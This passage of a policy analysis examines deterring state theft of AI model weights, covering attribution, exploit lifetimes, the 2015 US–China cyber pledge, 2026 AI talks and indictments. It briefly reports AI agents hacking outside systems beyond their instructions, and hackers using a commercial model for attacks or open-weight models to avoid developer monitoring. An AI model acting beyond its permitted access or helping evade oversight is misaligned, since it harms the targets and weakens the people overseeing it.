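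A hacker's choice of AI model affects the chance of detection because some developers can see what their customers are doing. In 2025 Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught them only because the attack ran on its platform, where it has staff who look for abuse. Hackers who download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can avoid this monitoring by running it on their own machines. According to Lee's article, the companies behind Chinese models also do not report criminal use of their products.

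AI can also disguise a group's habits. Lawfare describes a hacking group called SilkParasite that uses AI to write more families of malicious software, so investigators have more trouble linking one attack to the next.

AI agents could also make it harder to prove who ordered a theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their agents hacked into outside systems. A government caught stealing weights could claim that its agent had gone beyond its instructions, and investigators would need to know what those instructions were.

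But investigators can identify hackers without identifying the model they used. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model Chinese groups were using, but it still linked them to the Chinese government and obtained scripts and logs that showed how they used AI. The logs that Hunt.io found also came from a campaign that relied on AI tools. Agents can also be conspicuous because they work so fast. In the 2025 campaign, Claude at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that Just Security calls impossible for human operators. Monitoring software might detect that sooner than a patient human intruder.

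AI has also traditionally helped defenders do more work and respond to attacks in real time, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025). Until 2025 most security professionals thought AI was improving defence faster than it was scaling up attacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. Both sources expect newer systems to help attackers more. *Tipping the Scales* argues that this is partly because the most powerful capabilities increasingly require a lot of computing power, whereas most automated security tools have needed little.

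The two sides of this argument are partly about different steps. Lee's evidence mostly concerns identification, while the best evidence for defenders concerns noticing. Suppose AI monitoring raises a developer's chance of noticing a theft from 50 to 70 per cent, while agents cut the chance of then identifying the thief from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of naming the thief would barely move, from 25 to 24.5 per cent. But the thief would be more likely to lose exploits and access, because a developer can shut out an intruder without knowing who it is. I'd expect this pattern

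 to hold mainly for developers that watch their own networks closely.

Chinese developers may also make their models less useful to hackers. By November 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. But hackers can still use open-weight models they have already downloaded, and an export ban would not by itself stop China's own agencies from using new models.

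## Losing secret exploits, network access and human sources

Unlike sanctions and prison sentences, the operational loss, u in the rule for the attacker's decision, does not depend on anyone naming the thief.

### How use exposes an exploit

An attack can leave traces, such as a crashed program, an odd log-in or data flowing to an unfamiliar server. If the victim or a security company uses these traces to find the flaw and the vendor fixes it, the exploit can stop working, even against targets the hackers have not yet attacked.

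Some attackers are willing to lose an exploit once they have the data they want. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, describes a criminal campaign against users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which is business software. The hackers were using one or two unknown flaws by 9 August 2025, weeks before a fix existed. In late September an extortion group emailed executives at many organisations, claiming to hold their data. Those emails made it almost certain that Oracle would look for the flaws. A spy agency that hopes to read an AI developer's files for years has much more reason to avoid detection.

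The discovery of one exploit can also expose others that the attacker never used. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), people who search for flaws said that once a flaw becomes public, others flock to the same part of the code to look for more. For the same reason, sellers generally offer similar exploits to different customers only if they think that the discovery of one won't lead to the discovery of the other.

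An exploit keeps some value after a fix is released, because many customers install the fix late or never. Ablon and Bogart mention the Conficker worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after its discovery. But other groups rush to attack unfixed systems as soon as a flaw is public, so the original owner loses exclusive use of the exploit. An AI developer that installs fixes promptly will be among the first targets on which the exploit stops working.

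### The value of the lost use

What an attacker loses with a burned exploit is its future use. The purchase price is gone whether or not the exploit survives.

Suppose an agency paid $2 million for an exploit that supports four operations a year. Each operation is worth $3 million to the agency after other costs, and the agency expects the exploit to last another five years. Its future use is worth 4 × $3 million × 5 = $60 million, or 30 times what the agency paid. If using the exploit to steal from an AI developer has a 50% chance of getting it discovered and patched, the expected loss is $30 million, which is the value of u in the first section's example.

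The loss is much smaller if the agency can get a substitute. Suppose a replacement costs $5 million and takes three months to arrive, and the agency misses one operation worth $3 million while it waits. Burning the exploit then costs the agency $8 million, and the expected loss is $4 million. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on how long exploits last and how easily the agency can replace them.

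### How long exploits lasted before 2017

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from an unnamed private group. They thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. For 127 of the exploits, they estimated how long each flaw stayed secret after the group found it. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study.

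The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, half less than about five years, and a quarter more than nine and a half. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software clearly predicted how long an exploit would last, although the sample may have been too small to show a difference. An agency with similar exploits would have struggled to tell which to use first.

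Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. The yearly figure is a poor guide to how long exploits last. At that rate, their average life would be about 17 years. The 6.9-year estimate comes from a different calculation, which left out exploits for abandoned software that no vendor will ever fix.

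Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted how many of these flaws a separate party had also reported. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent. It was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 21.9 per cent for Android and about 3 per cent for OpenSSL, though OpenSSL supplied only 57 of the flaws. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

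Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties, including professional bug hunters and Google's own staff, reported the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret flaws with those that became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who look for flaws to exploit may use different techniques from people who look for flaws to report, and so find different flaws. Their data are closer to an intelligence agency's position, but come from a single source. Herr and colleagues accept that they can't say how their rates apply to an agency's stock of flaws, because outsiders don't know what is in it.

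Rediscovery also makes exploits less worth saving. An agency that expects to lose an exploit soon anyway gives up little by using it now.

Neither study shows how often exploits are lost because they were used. Most people in the business told Ablon and Bogart that their exploits usually stopped working because the vendor had rewritten the code, often without knowing that it contained a security flaw. None blamed a customer's operation. This suggests that use doesn't cause the loss of many exploits, but the evidence is not very strong, because customers rarely tell developers how, or whether, they use an exploit. Exploits can also be lost through insiders, as when Peter Williams, an executive at a defence contractor, sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

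### Zero-days in recent attacks

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was public. Some of their figures go back further:

| Zero-days used in attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known cases | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Linked to Chinese state espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Linked to groups seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

All 90 flaws from 2025 now have fixes, so attackers can no longer use them as zero-days. But the count includes only detected and disclosed attacks. If attackers used another 90 zero-days without anyone noticing, the chance of losing one by using it would be half what the public cases suggest, and nobody outside the agencies knows the real number. The yearly count has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, so fear of losing exploits hasn't stopped attackers from using them.

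Some attackers buy exploits from vendors and so bear only part of the loss when they expose one. The vendor loses its other sales of that exploit and its other customers lose their access, while the careless customer might pay more next time. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days to particular kinds of attacker, and 18 of those definitely or probably to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments.

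Charrier and colleagues also see signs that Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits. If four groups rely equally on an exploit whose future use is worth $60 million, a group that exposes it loses only $15 million. Unless someone above the groups decides which exploits each may use, each has reason to take risks at the others' expense.

### What a stock of exploits changes

RAND's point that states reuse their tools is mainly about money, which is m in the rule. A large stock of tools also makes losing one less damaging to operations, because the agency has spares.

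Ablon and Bogart's median life of about five years gives a rough idea of how much spare exploits help. If each of an agency's exploits for a product has a 50 per cent chance of surviving five years, independently of the others, then an agency with one exploit has a 50 per cent chance of still having a way in after five years. With two exploits the chance is 75 per cent, and with three it is 87.5 per cent. Exposing its only exploit therefore lowers the agency's chance by 50 percentage points, while exposing one of three lowers it by only 12.5. The real benefit of spares is probably smaller, because finding one flaw often leads researchers to others nearby.

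Agencies can also replace lost exploits. The group in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw. It built 71 per cent of its exploits within a month, although one took more than two and a half years. These times exclude the search for the flaw, which can be harder. Ablon and Bogart still concluded that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

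Breaking into a well-defended system can take several exploits in sequence, and some of the phone attacks that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws. If a defender exposes one, the whole sequence fails until the attacker finds a substitute. An AI developer that forces intruders to use several rare exploits therefore makes a break-in less likely and gives intruders more to lose by trying.

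### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper to replace

Software makers were automating the search for flaws long before modern AI. Many use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to other software to make it crash. The Chrome team's fuzzing system can file its own bug reports, and Herr and colleagues counted it as a finder when an outsider reported the same flaw. But Ablon and Bogart cite research suggesting that fuzzers catch only a small share of flaws, and some exploit teams were proud of searching entirely by hand. Flaws that took an expert weeks of reading to find were fairly safe from fuzzers.

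AI systems that can analyse code may be able to find those flaws too. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and build exploits faster, and defenders to use AI agents to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

If attackers gain more from AI, losing an exploit will cost them less. In the earlier example, the agency lost $8 million when a replacement cost $5 million and took three months. If AI cut the price to $1 million and the time to one week, the agency would lose about $1.2 million.

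If AI helps defenders more than attackers, exploits will stop working sooner. Suppose the exploit in the example had one year left instead of five. Its future use would be worth $12 million instead of $60 million, so the agency would have less reason to save it. Agencies with large stocks of exploits might even attack more for a while, to use them before defenders' AI systems found the flaws.

So AI could make operational losses less of a deterrent whichever side it helps more. But developers would be much safer if it helped defenders more, because attackers would have fewer working exploits and a lower chance of success, p. Defenders would also have to fix flaws quickly, since finding them sooner helps little if customers take months to install the fixes.

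AI might also lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws more often. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap might be low partly because the two sides used different techniques. If both now use similar AI models to search the same code, rediscovery rates could rise well above the 2017 estimates.

### Losing access to a network

Access to a developer's network can be more valuable than the exploit used to gain it. An intruder who has spent months learning where the research code is and which accounts can open it loses that work when the developer shuts them out. The developer will probably also search for other intruders and tighten its defences, making the next attempt harder.

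The risk of losing access gives an intruder a reason to limit what it takes. Suppose an agency is secretly reading a developer's research messages, which are worth $5 million a month to it, and expects to continue for another 20 months. That access is worth $100 million. Copying the latest model's weights would create much more traffic and might carry an 80 per cent risk of discovery, for an expected loss of $80 million. If the agency expects to gain more than $80 million from the weights, it should copy them. Otherwise, it should keep reading or wait for a more valuable model.

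Intruders can reduce the risk by hiding where developers rarely look. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese groups concentrate on routers, security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so an intruder may be able to stay for a long time.

A foothold can also help an attacker replace exploits that defenders have discovered. In a 2025 campaign, hackers linked to China took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the hackers could use such material to find new flaws in the companies' products. If so, a break-in that exposed one of their zero-days might give them several more.

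### Losing human sources

An intelligence service usually needs much longer to replace a spy than an exploit. Its officers must find an employee with the right access, learn what might persuade them, win their trust and arrange a safe way to communicate, which can take years. A volunteer can save some of this work, but the service can't count on another one appearing when the first is caught.

A human source has far more at stake than the agency, since some countries punish spying with death. Even an officer who cares little about the source has to consider how an arrest would look to the next person the agency tries to recruit.

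The discovery of one source can expose others if they share a handler, a meeting place or a means of communication. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported, citing former American officials, that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. At least a dozen of them died. Some American investigators suspected a traitor inside the CIA, while others thought the Chinese had broken into the system it used to contact its sources. The losses crippled American spying in China for years. A thief's own officers can also expose its operations. A single KGB officer, code-named Farewell, exposed much of the Soviet Union's effort to steal Western technology.

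The CIA's sources in China were spying on a government that could execute them. A Chinese source inside a Californian AI developer would face prison instead, and a careful intelligence service could keep that person separate from its other sources. The CIA's losses in China therefore show how severe such losses can be, but a typical AI theft would risk less.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human intelligence threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible at every grade of attacker, from the amateurs of OC1 to the largest state operations of OC5. If the experts counted willingness as part of feasibility, as RAND's experts did in 2024, they expected even attackers with little money to think the risks worth taking.

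A high rating for an amateur is plausible because there are much easier ways to learn secrets from people than recruiting a spy over several years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees may reveal insights by accident in casual conversations, conference talks and social settings. Someone who asks a researcher a few friendly questions at a conference has almost nothing to lose, because if the researcher won't answer, they can ask someone else.

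Developers can make sources harder to replace by telling fewer people each secret. Suppose a service could recruit one employee in a hundred. If 500 people know a training method, about five of them are potential sources, so losing one is a setback. If only 20 people know it, the expected number is 0.2, and a service that has a source among them is unlikely to find another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of their defences, mainly because it leaves fewer places from which an insight can leak. Compartmentalization also gives a service that already has a source a reason to be careful with them.

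### Which thefts these losses prevent

In the first section's example, the chance of success was 0.3 and the costs came to $100 million, including $30 million of expected operational loss. The agency would steal an asset worth more than $100 million / 0.3 = $333 million to it. With no operational loss, the costs would be $70 million and the threshold would fall to $233 million. So the risk of losing exploits prevents the theft of assets worth between $233 million and $333 million. The agency wouldn't steal assets worth less than $233 million even without that risk, and it would still steal the leading model's weights, which were worth $1,000 million to it.

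These losses therefore seem more likely to make attackers selective about what they steal than to prevent theft. Ablon and Bogart observed that most attacks use flaws that are already public, and that many attackers trick an employee with an email. This is consistent with attackers saving their zero-days for targets they cannot reach otherwise, although they may just prefer easy methods. No public record shows how often an agency has called off a theft to protect an exploit or a source.

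An intelligence agency's reluctance to risk its exploits and sources protects some developers much more than others. An agency with a few exceptional exploits may decide not to risk them on a company whose models are a year behind, but a leading developer is the kind of target it was saving them for. Caution will probably at most delay a theft from a leading developer. Delay is especially likely if the agency has one irreplaceable source inside the company and thinks the next model will be worth more than the current one.

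## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber espionage

The agreement that Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015 is a test of whether the threat of penalties can restrain a state. Detected hacking fell steeply, but most of the fall came before the pledge, and Xi had his own reasons for wanting it.

### From the 2014 charges to the pledge

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The hackers had made this easier by using the army's hacking network to access their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). That May the Pentagon accused China's military of hacking American companies, and Obama prepared to raise the issue with Xi at a summit in June. Then Edward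 Snowden's leaks turned public attention to American spying. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes this as a setback for US efforts to confront China.

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. According to the indictment, a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Prosecutors also accused the officers of stealing thousands of files from the American subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German solar company. They implied that Chinese exporters of solar products had received the files, but did not identify which ones. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute told MIT Technology Review that some 400 firms fit that description.

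Sanctions could reach those companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and firms involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. In late August, about a month before Xi's state visit, the press reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before the visit, Obama told business leaders that his measures would show he was more than "mildly upset". Chinese officials hurried to negotiate a deal. Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, wrote that the threat seemed to have worked, but wondered whether China had really changed its policy or only wanted to avoid sanctions and protect a summit that mattered to Xi.

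### What the governments promised

Each government agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied to theft intended to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). To show a breach, an accuser would therefore have to establish all of the following:

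- **A government's role.** A government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it.
- **A digital method.** The thief used computers or networks. Bribing an engineer to describe a secret process over dinner would not count.
- **A commercial purpose.** The government meant to help companies. Spying for national security remained outside the pledge, even when the victim was a private firm.

The United States wanted the exemption for national security because it spies for that purpose too. Earlier in 2015, American officials learned that hackers had taken data on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. The administration treated this as ordinary political espionage. Segal notes that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them" for it.

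Xi's spoken promise was broader than the written one. In the official translation, he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, without limiting this to theft for commercial advantage. But he also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of China's 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this, according to The White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The Chinese government could therefore answer an accusation by blaming hackers who acted without orders.

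The agreement set no penalty for a breach and gave neither side inspection rights. It committed both governments to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Officials met in December 2015 and June 2016, and in August 2016 China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was working. Obama kept his sanctions order in reserve. He had told Xi that he would use it against thefts committed before or after the agreement, and said at the news conference that the question was "are words followed by actions?" If it broke the pledge, China therefore risked much the same sanctions as before, plus the embarrassment of having gone back on its leader's word.

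The commitment soon spread to other countries, so breaking it would embarrass a government in front of more of them. China made a similar deal with the United Kingdom a month later. In November 2015 the members of the Group of Twenty (G20), which include Brazil and Russia, accepted the norm against hacking companies for their intellectual property. Each government would still have to decide for itself whether to punish a member that broke the norm.

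### Evidence that intrusions fell

FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it identified 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations, monitoring service and security products, so they mainly reflect what happened to its customers.

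FireEye plotted the number of active compromises each month. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and MIT Technology Review give figures for some months. Their figures differ slightly on when the number peaked, but all show a large fall.

| Month | Compromises | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal |
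| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

On these figures, the monthly count fell by about 60 before the pledge and by less than 10 after it. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

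However, a fall in the monthly count does not necessarily mean that hackers broke in less often. FireEye found only 262 compromises in about 40 months, or fewer than seven a month, so a monthly figure of 70 evidently includes intruders who had broken in earlier and were still there. If hackers break into six networks a month and stay in each for a year, 72 compromises are active at any time. If defenders learn to evict them within a month, only six are active, even though the hackers break in as often as before. Defenders probably did not improve that much in two years, but shorter stays could explain some of the fall.

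The blog emptywheel also noted that FireEye's most recent figures might rise later if the company was called to break-ins that had begun months or years earlier. But this delay could explain the whole fall only if FireEye had missed more than nine in ten of the compromises active in May 2016. The figure for September 2015 was also already low, even though investigators had had nine more months to find those intruders.

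Intelligence officials saw a decline too. National Security Agency director Michael Rogers testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had fallen, and CIA director John Brennan later said that American agencies were uncovering fewer attacks. But in June a senior official told reporters that the government was not ready to declare China in full compliance, according to NDTV.

The first reports after the pledge had been much less encouraging. The security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of at least seven American companies within three weeks. Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that five were technology companies and two were pharmaceutical companies. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the announcement, and CrowdStrike blocked all of the attempts.

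CrowdStrike thought the pledge clearly covered these victims, but the choice of victim is weak evidence of motive, since intelligence agencies also have reasons to hack technology companies. CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told eWEEK that the firm had no specific information about the hackers' chain of command. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, objected that Beijing might well have been keeping its word, and emptywheel (2015) argued that CrowdStrike had not proved continuing commercial theft. Three weeks was also a short time for new orders to reach every group.

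CrowdStrike's report is compatible with FireEye's because CrowdStrike described attempts and FireEye counted successful entries. FireEye also found that hacking of companies had continued, with 13 of the groups it tracked compromising corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal them.

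### Why they fell

The timing is consistent with the 2014 charges having had some effect. The sanctions threat may have deepened the decline but cannot have started it, because Obama signed his order almost a year after the decline began. FireEye's Kevin Mandia listed the threat among several causes. Fear of American penalties appears to have changed the behaviour of one group in his firm's study, although a new assignment from Beijing would have produced the same pattern. The group broke into the networks of several American victims through 2014, then apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States while continuing to attack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. It still compromised American servers, presumably to use them in operations elsewhere.

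James Lewis, a Washington analyst, thought China was complying with the pledge mainly because Xi wanted to modernize the army and reduce corruption. On this view, some officers had been using state equipment to steal for private profit. The allegation that a company hired Unit 61398 supports this. Xi announced his anti-corruption campaign in January 2013, and two years later China placed 16 senior officers under investigation, some for selling ranks. The campaign gave officers who had been selling stolen files to companies more to fear from their own government than from American prosecutors.

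The anti-corruption drive fits the timing better than the army's reorganisation. Xi had begun to centralise control earlier, but he put the army's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force only on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline. Both reforms could explain a shift from commercial to military and political targets. Segal cites a report by the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Hackers who wanted to avoid American sanctions might also have turned to Russia, so the increase does not show whether the reforms or the threat of sanctions caused the shift.

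A move to fewer and stealthier operations would have reduced the count even if China wanted the same secrets. Austin thinks Chinese hackers had been collecting data indiscriminately and sorting it afterwards, then switched to selected targets. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, suspected that Beijing had told its hackers to keep stealing what was worth having, but less obviously. FireEye saw one group make such a change. After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool the group used heavily, the group developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection.

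The hacking may also have moved to different hackers. According to Segal, unnamed officials told *The Washington Post* in 2015 that the charges against the army officers had shifted much of the activity to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If new groups took over, a count based on known groups would fall, at least until investigators found the new ones.

Lewis's test of the pledge is whether products made from stolen secrets stop appearing. It avoids some of these problems because it measures successful theft rather than attempts, and the two can fall by very different amounts. Suppose hackers make 70 careless intrusions, each with a 10 per cent chance of yielding a valuable secret, and later make ten careful ones, each with a 50 per cent chance. Intrusions have fallen by 86 per cent, but the expected number of stolen secrets has fallen by only 29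 per cent, from seven to five. FireEye's count is between the two measures, since a hacker who succeeds in entering a network may still leave without a secret.

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. Its chief intelligence strategist, Daniel McWhorter, said that China could make the agreement because it had already changed direction. This explanation seems to fit the dates best. American pressure probably made Xi more willing to make the pledge, and perhaps quicker to rein in his officers, but the pledge itself can explain little of the decline.

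How much China gave up also matters. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that less commercial hacking was no significant loss for China as a whole, but "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". If so, V, the value of the stolen material, was high for the people who ran the operations and much lower for Xi, who could stop them, so a modest threat could change his mind. The same threat would probably achieve less if Xi himself badly wanted the stolen asset.

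### Evidence of renewed theft

By 2018 the US government was accusing China of continuing its commercial cyber espionage. The Office of the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government was supporting the hacking of American companies, and the Trump administration used its findings to justify tariffs. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men it said belonged to the hacking group APT10, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security.

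A government finding of this kind can draw on secret intelligence and complaints from many companies, so it can describe a pattern that no single case would reveal. But the Trade Representative was building a case for trade penalties, and the accused could not contest it at a trial. An indictment is narrower. It names people and describes particular acts, which other investigators can compare with their own records, but it remains an accusation until a court convicts someone.

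An indictment also proves a breach of the pledge only if the charged acts meet its conditions. The thefts must have happened after 25 September 2015, which matters when a case covers many years. A link to the ministry would establish the government's role, but prosecutors can win a hacking case without proving that the ministry wanted to help Chinese companies. Neither type of document measures total theft. The 2018 accusations could mean that China had stopped and started again, or that the ministry's hackers had carried on while the army's cut back. FireEye's cases from 2016 and the reported shift to the ministry make the second explanation more likely.

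### Whether the pledge covers AI

The pledge would bar a government from stealing model weights for a company to sell, but not for an army to use. The government could use the same stolen copy for both purposes, because a general-purpose model can answer customers' questions and sort intercepted messages without being redesigned.

FireEye had already run into this problem with navigation technology, which is useful for both civilian products and weapons. It often could not tell whether hackers had broken in for economic or security reasons without knowing how the data was later used. With AI, even that knowledge may not be enough, because the pledge depends on the thief's intent. Beijing could say that it took a model for national security and that the commercial benefit was incidental. The United States would find this hard to disprove, and might not want to argue that advanced AI has no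 bearing on national security.

Some other methods of stealing AI also fall outside the pledge, or may do so. An employee who memorizes an algorithmic insight and repeats it to an intelligence officer does not use a computer, so the theft is not "cyber-enabled". It is unclear whether that term covers an employee who copies files to a personal drive without breaking into anything, because the two governments did not define it.

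Distillation raises the different question of whether a government has knowingly supported it. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A government that knows what a company is doing and doesn't intervene has arguably not supported it, although Obama said in 2015 that he expected Xi to take private hackers seriously when he learned of them.

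China also denies that distillation is theft. Its commerce ministry called it a common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. In 2015 Xi could condemn the theft of commercial secrets while denying that his government was responsible. Before a new agreement could cover distillation, the two sides would have to settle what companies may do with the outputs of another company's models.

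### The 2026 talks

The accusation came about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was again threatening sanctions, as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported. The lead-up to the 2015 summit was similar, but this time Trump and Xi do not appear to have announced any commitment on theft. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up".

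The new channel seems designed for accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. If an agent broke into an AI developer by mistake, the channel might help its government explain what happened. A government that had ordered the break-in would have no reason to report it, though it might use the channel to claim the break-in was an accident.

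Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and would warn each other of serious incidents. Theft is not among these topics either.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails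 could in principle include a rule against stealing models, but neither leader appears to have said they would.

Washington threatened sanctions over theft in 2026, but a quarrel would have put at risk its efforts to restore supplies of rare earths from China and to preserve a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. China had similar reasons to avoid a quarrel, so the truce could discourage both Chinese theft and American punishment of it. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to extend to AI the norm that the G20 accepted in 2015.

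## Arrest and extradition of intelligence officers, hackers and brokers

As far as the public record shows, none of the five army officers the United States charged in 2014 has appeared in an American court. Since 2014 American prosecutors have publicly charged roughly 150 people with hacking or running online influence campaigns for foreign states, and police have caught about one in 17 of them.

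### How an indictment works against someone abroad

An American indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence in private. The jurors need only find probable cause that the suspect committed a crime. But as *Persistent Enforcement* stresses, prosecutors must also be ready for a public trial, where they may be unable to use secret intelligence. If the suspect is abroad, the process usually runs as follows:

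1. **Sealing.** A judge keeps the charges secret so that the suspect has no warning.
2. **Travel.** The suspect enters a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States.
3. **Arrest.** Local police detain the suspect at the request of the United States, sometimes at an airport.
4. **Hearing.** A local court decides whether the request meets the treaty's conditions. One common condition is that the alleged act would be a crime in both countries. The court does not decide whether the suspect is guilty, and in many countries a minister makes the final decision.
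5. **Transfer.** Officers fly the suspect to the United States for trial.

Arrest and extradition depend on the other country's willingness to help. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the chemical weapons watchdog next door. The Russians had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. American prosecutors charged them later that year, when they were out of reach. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, writes that Swedish prosecutors declined to prosecute hackers from the same Russian agency because the hackers had acted for their government.

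Prosecutors must also decide how long to keep charges secret. Suspects who learn of the charges may stay at home to avoid arrest, but publishing them has the diplomatic uses Hickey of the Justice Department described. He told The Record, in *How the Justice Department Is Stepping up Its Efforts To Indict State-Sponsored Hackers* (2021), that the department generally unseals charges when it thinks the defendants are unlikely to visit the United States or an ally that would extradite them. Critics would prefer to keep more charges sealed in the hope of an arrest.

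### What charges cost without an arrest

A hacker facing US charges could have to give up foreign holidays, conferences, jobs and visits to children studying abroad, though Goldsmith and Williams thought this loss of travel too minor to change national policy. The FBI may also publish the hacker's photograph, and the State Department may offer a reward for information, as it did with up to $10 million after prosecutors charged staff of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, in 2025. The charges can stay open for decades, so a hacker may still be avoiding foreign travel long after leaving the job.

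Exposure can also end a career, because a service may not want to employ someone whose name and methods are public. It can expose colleagues too. *Persistent Enforcement* reports that after governments named the Russian officers whom the Dutch had caught, investigators at Bellingcat used a vehicle registration list to identify 305 possible members of the officers' agency.

### Four cases

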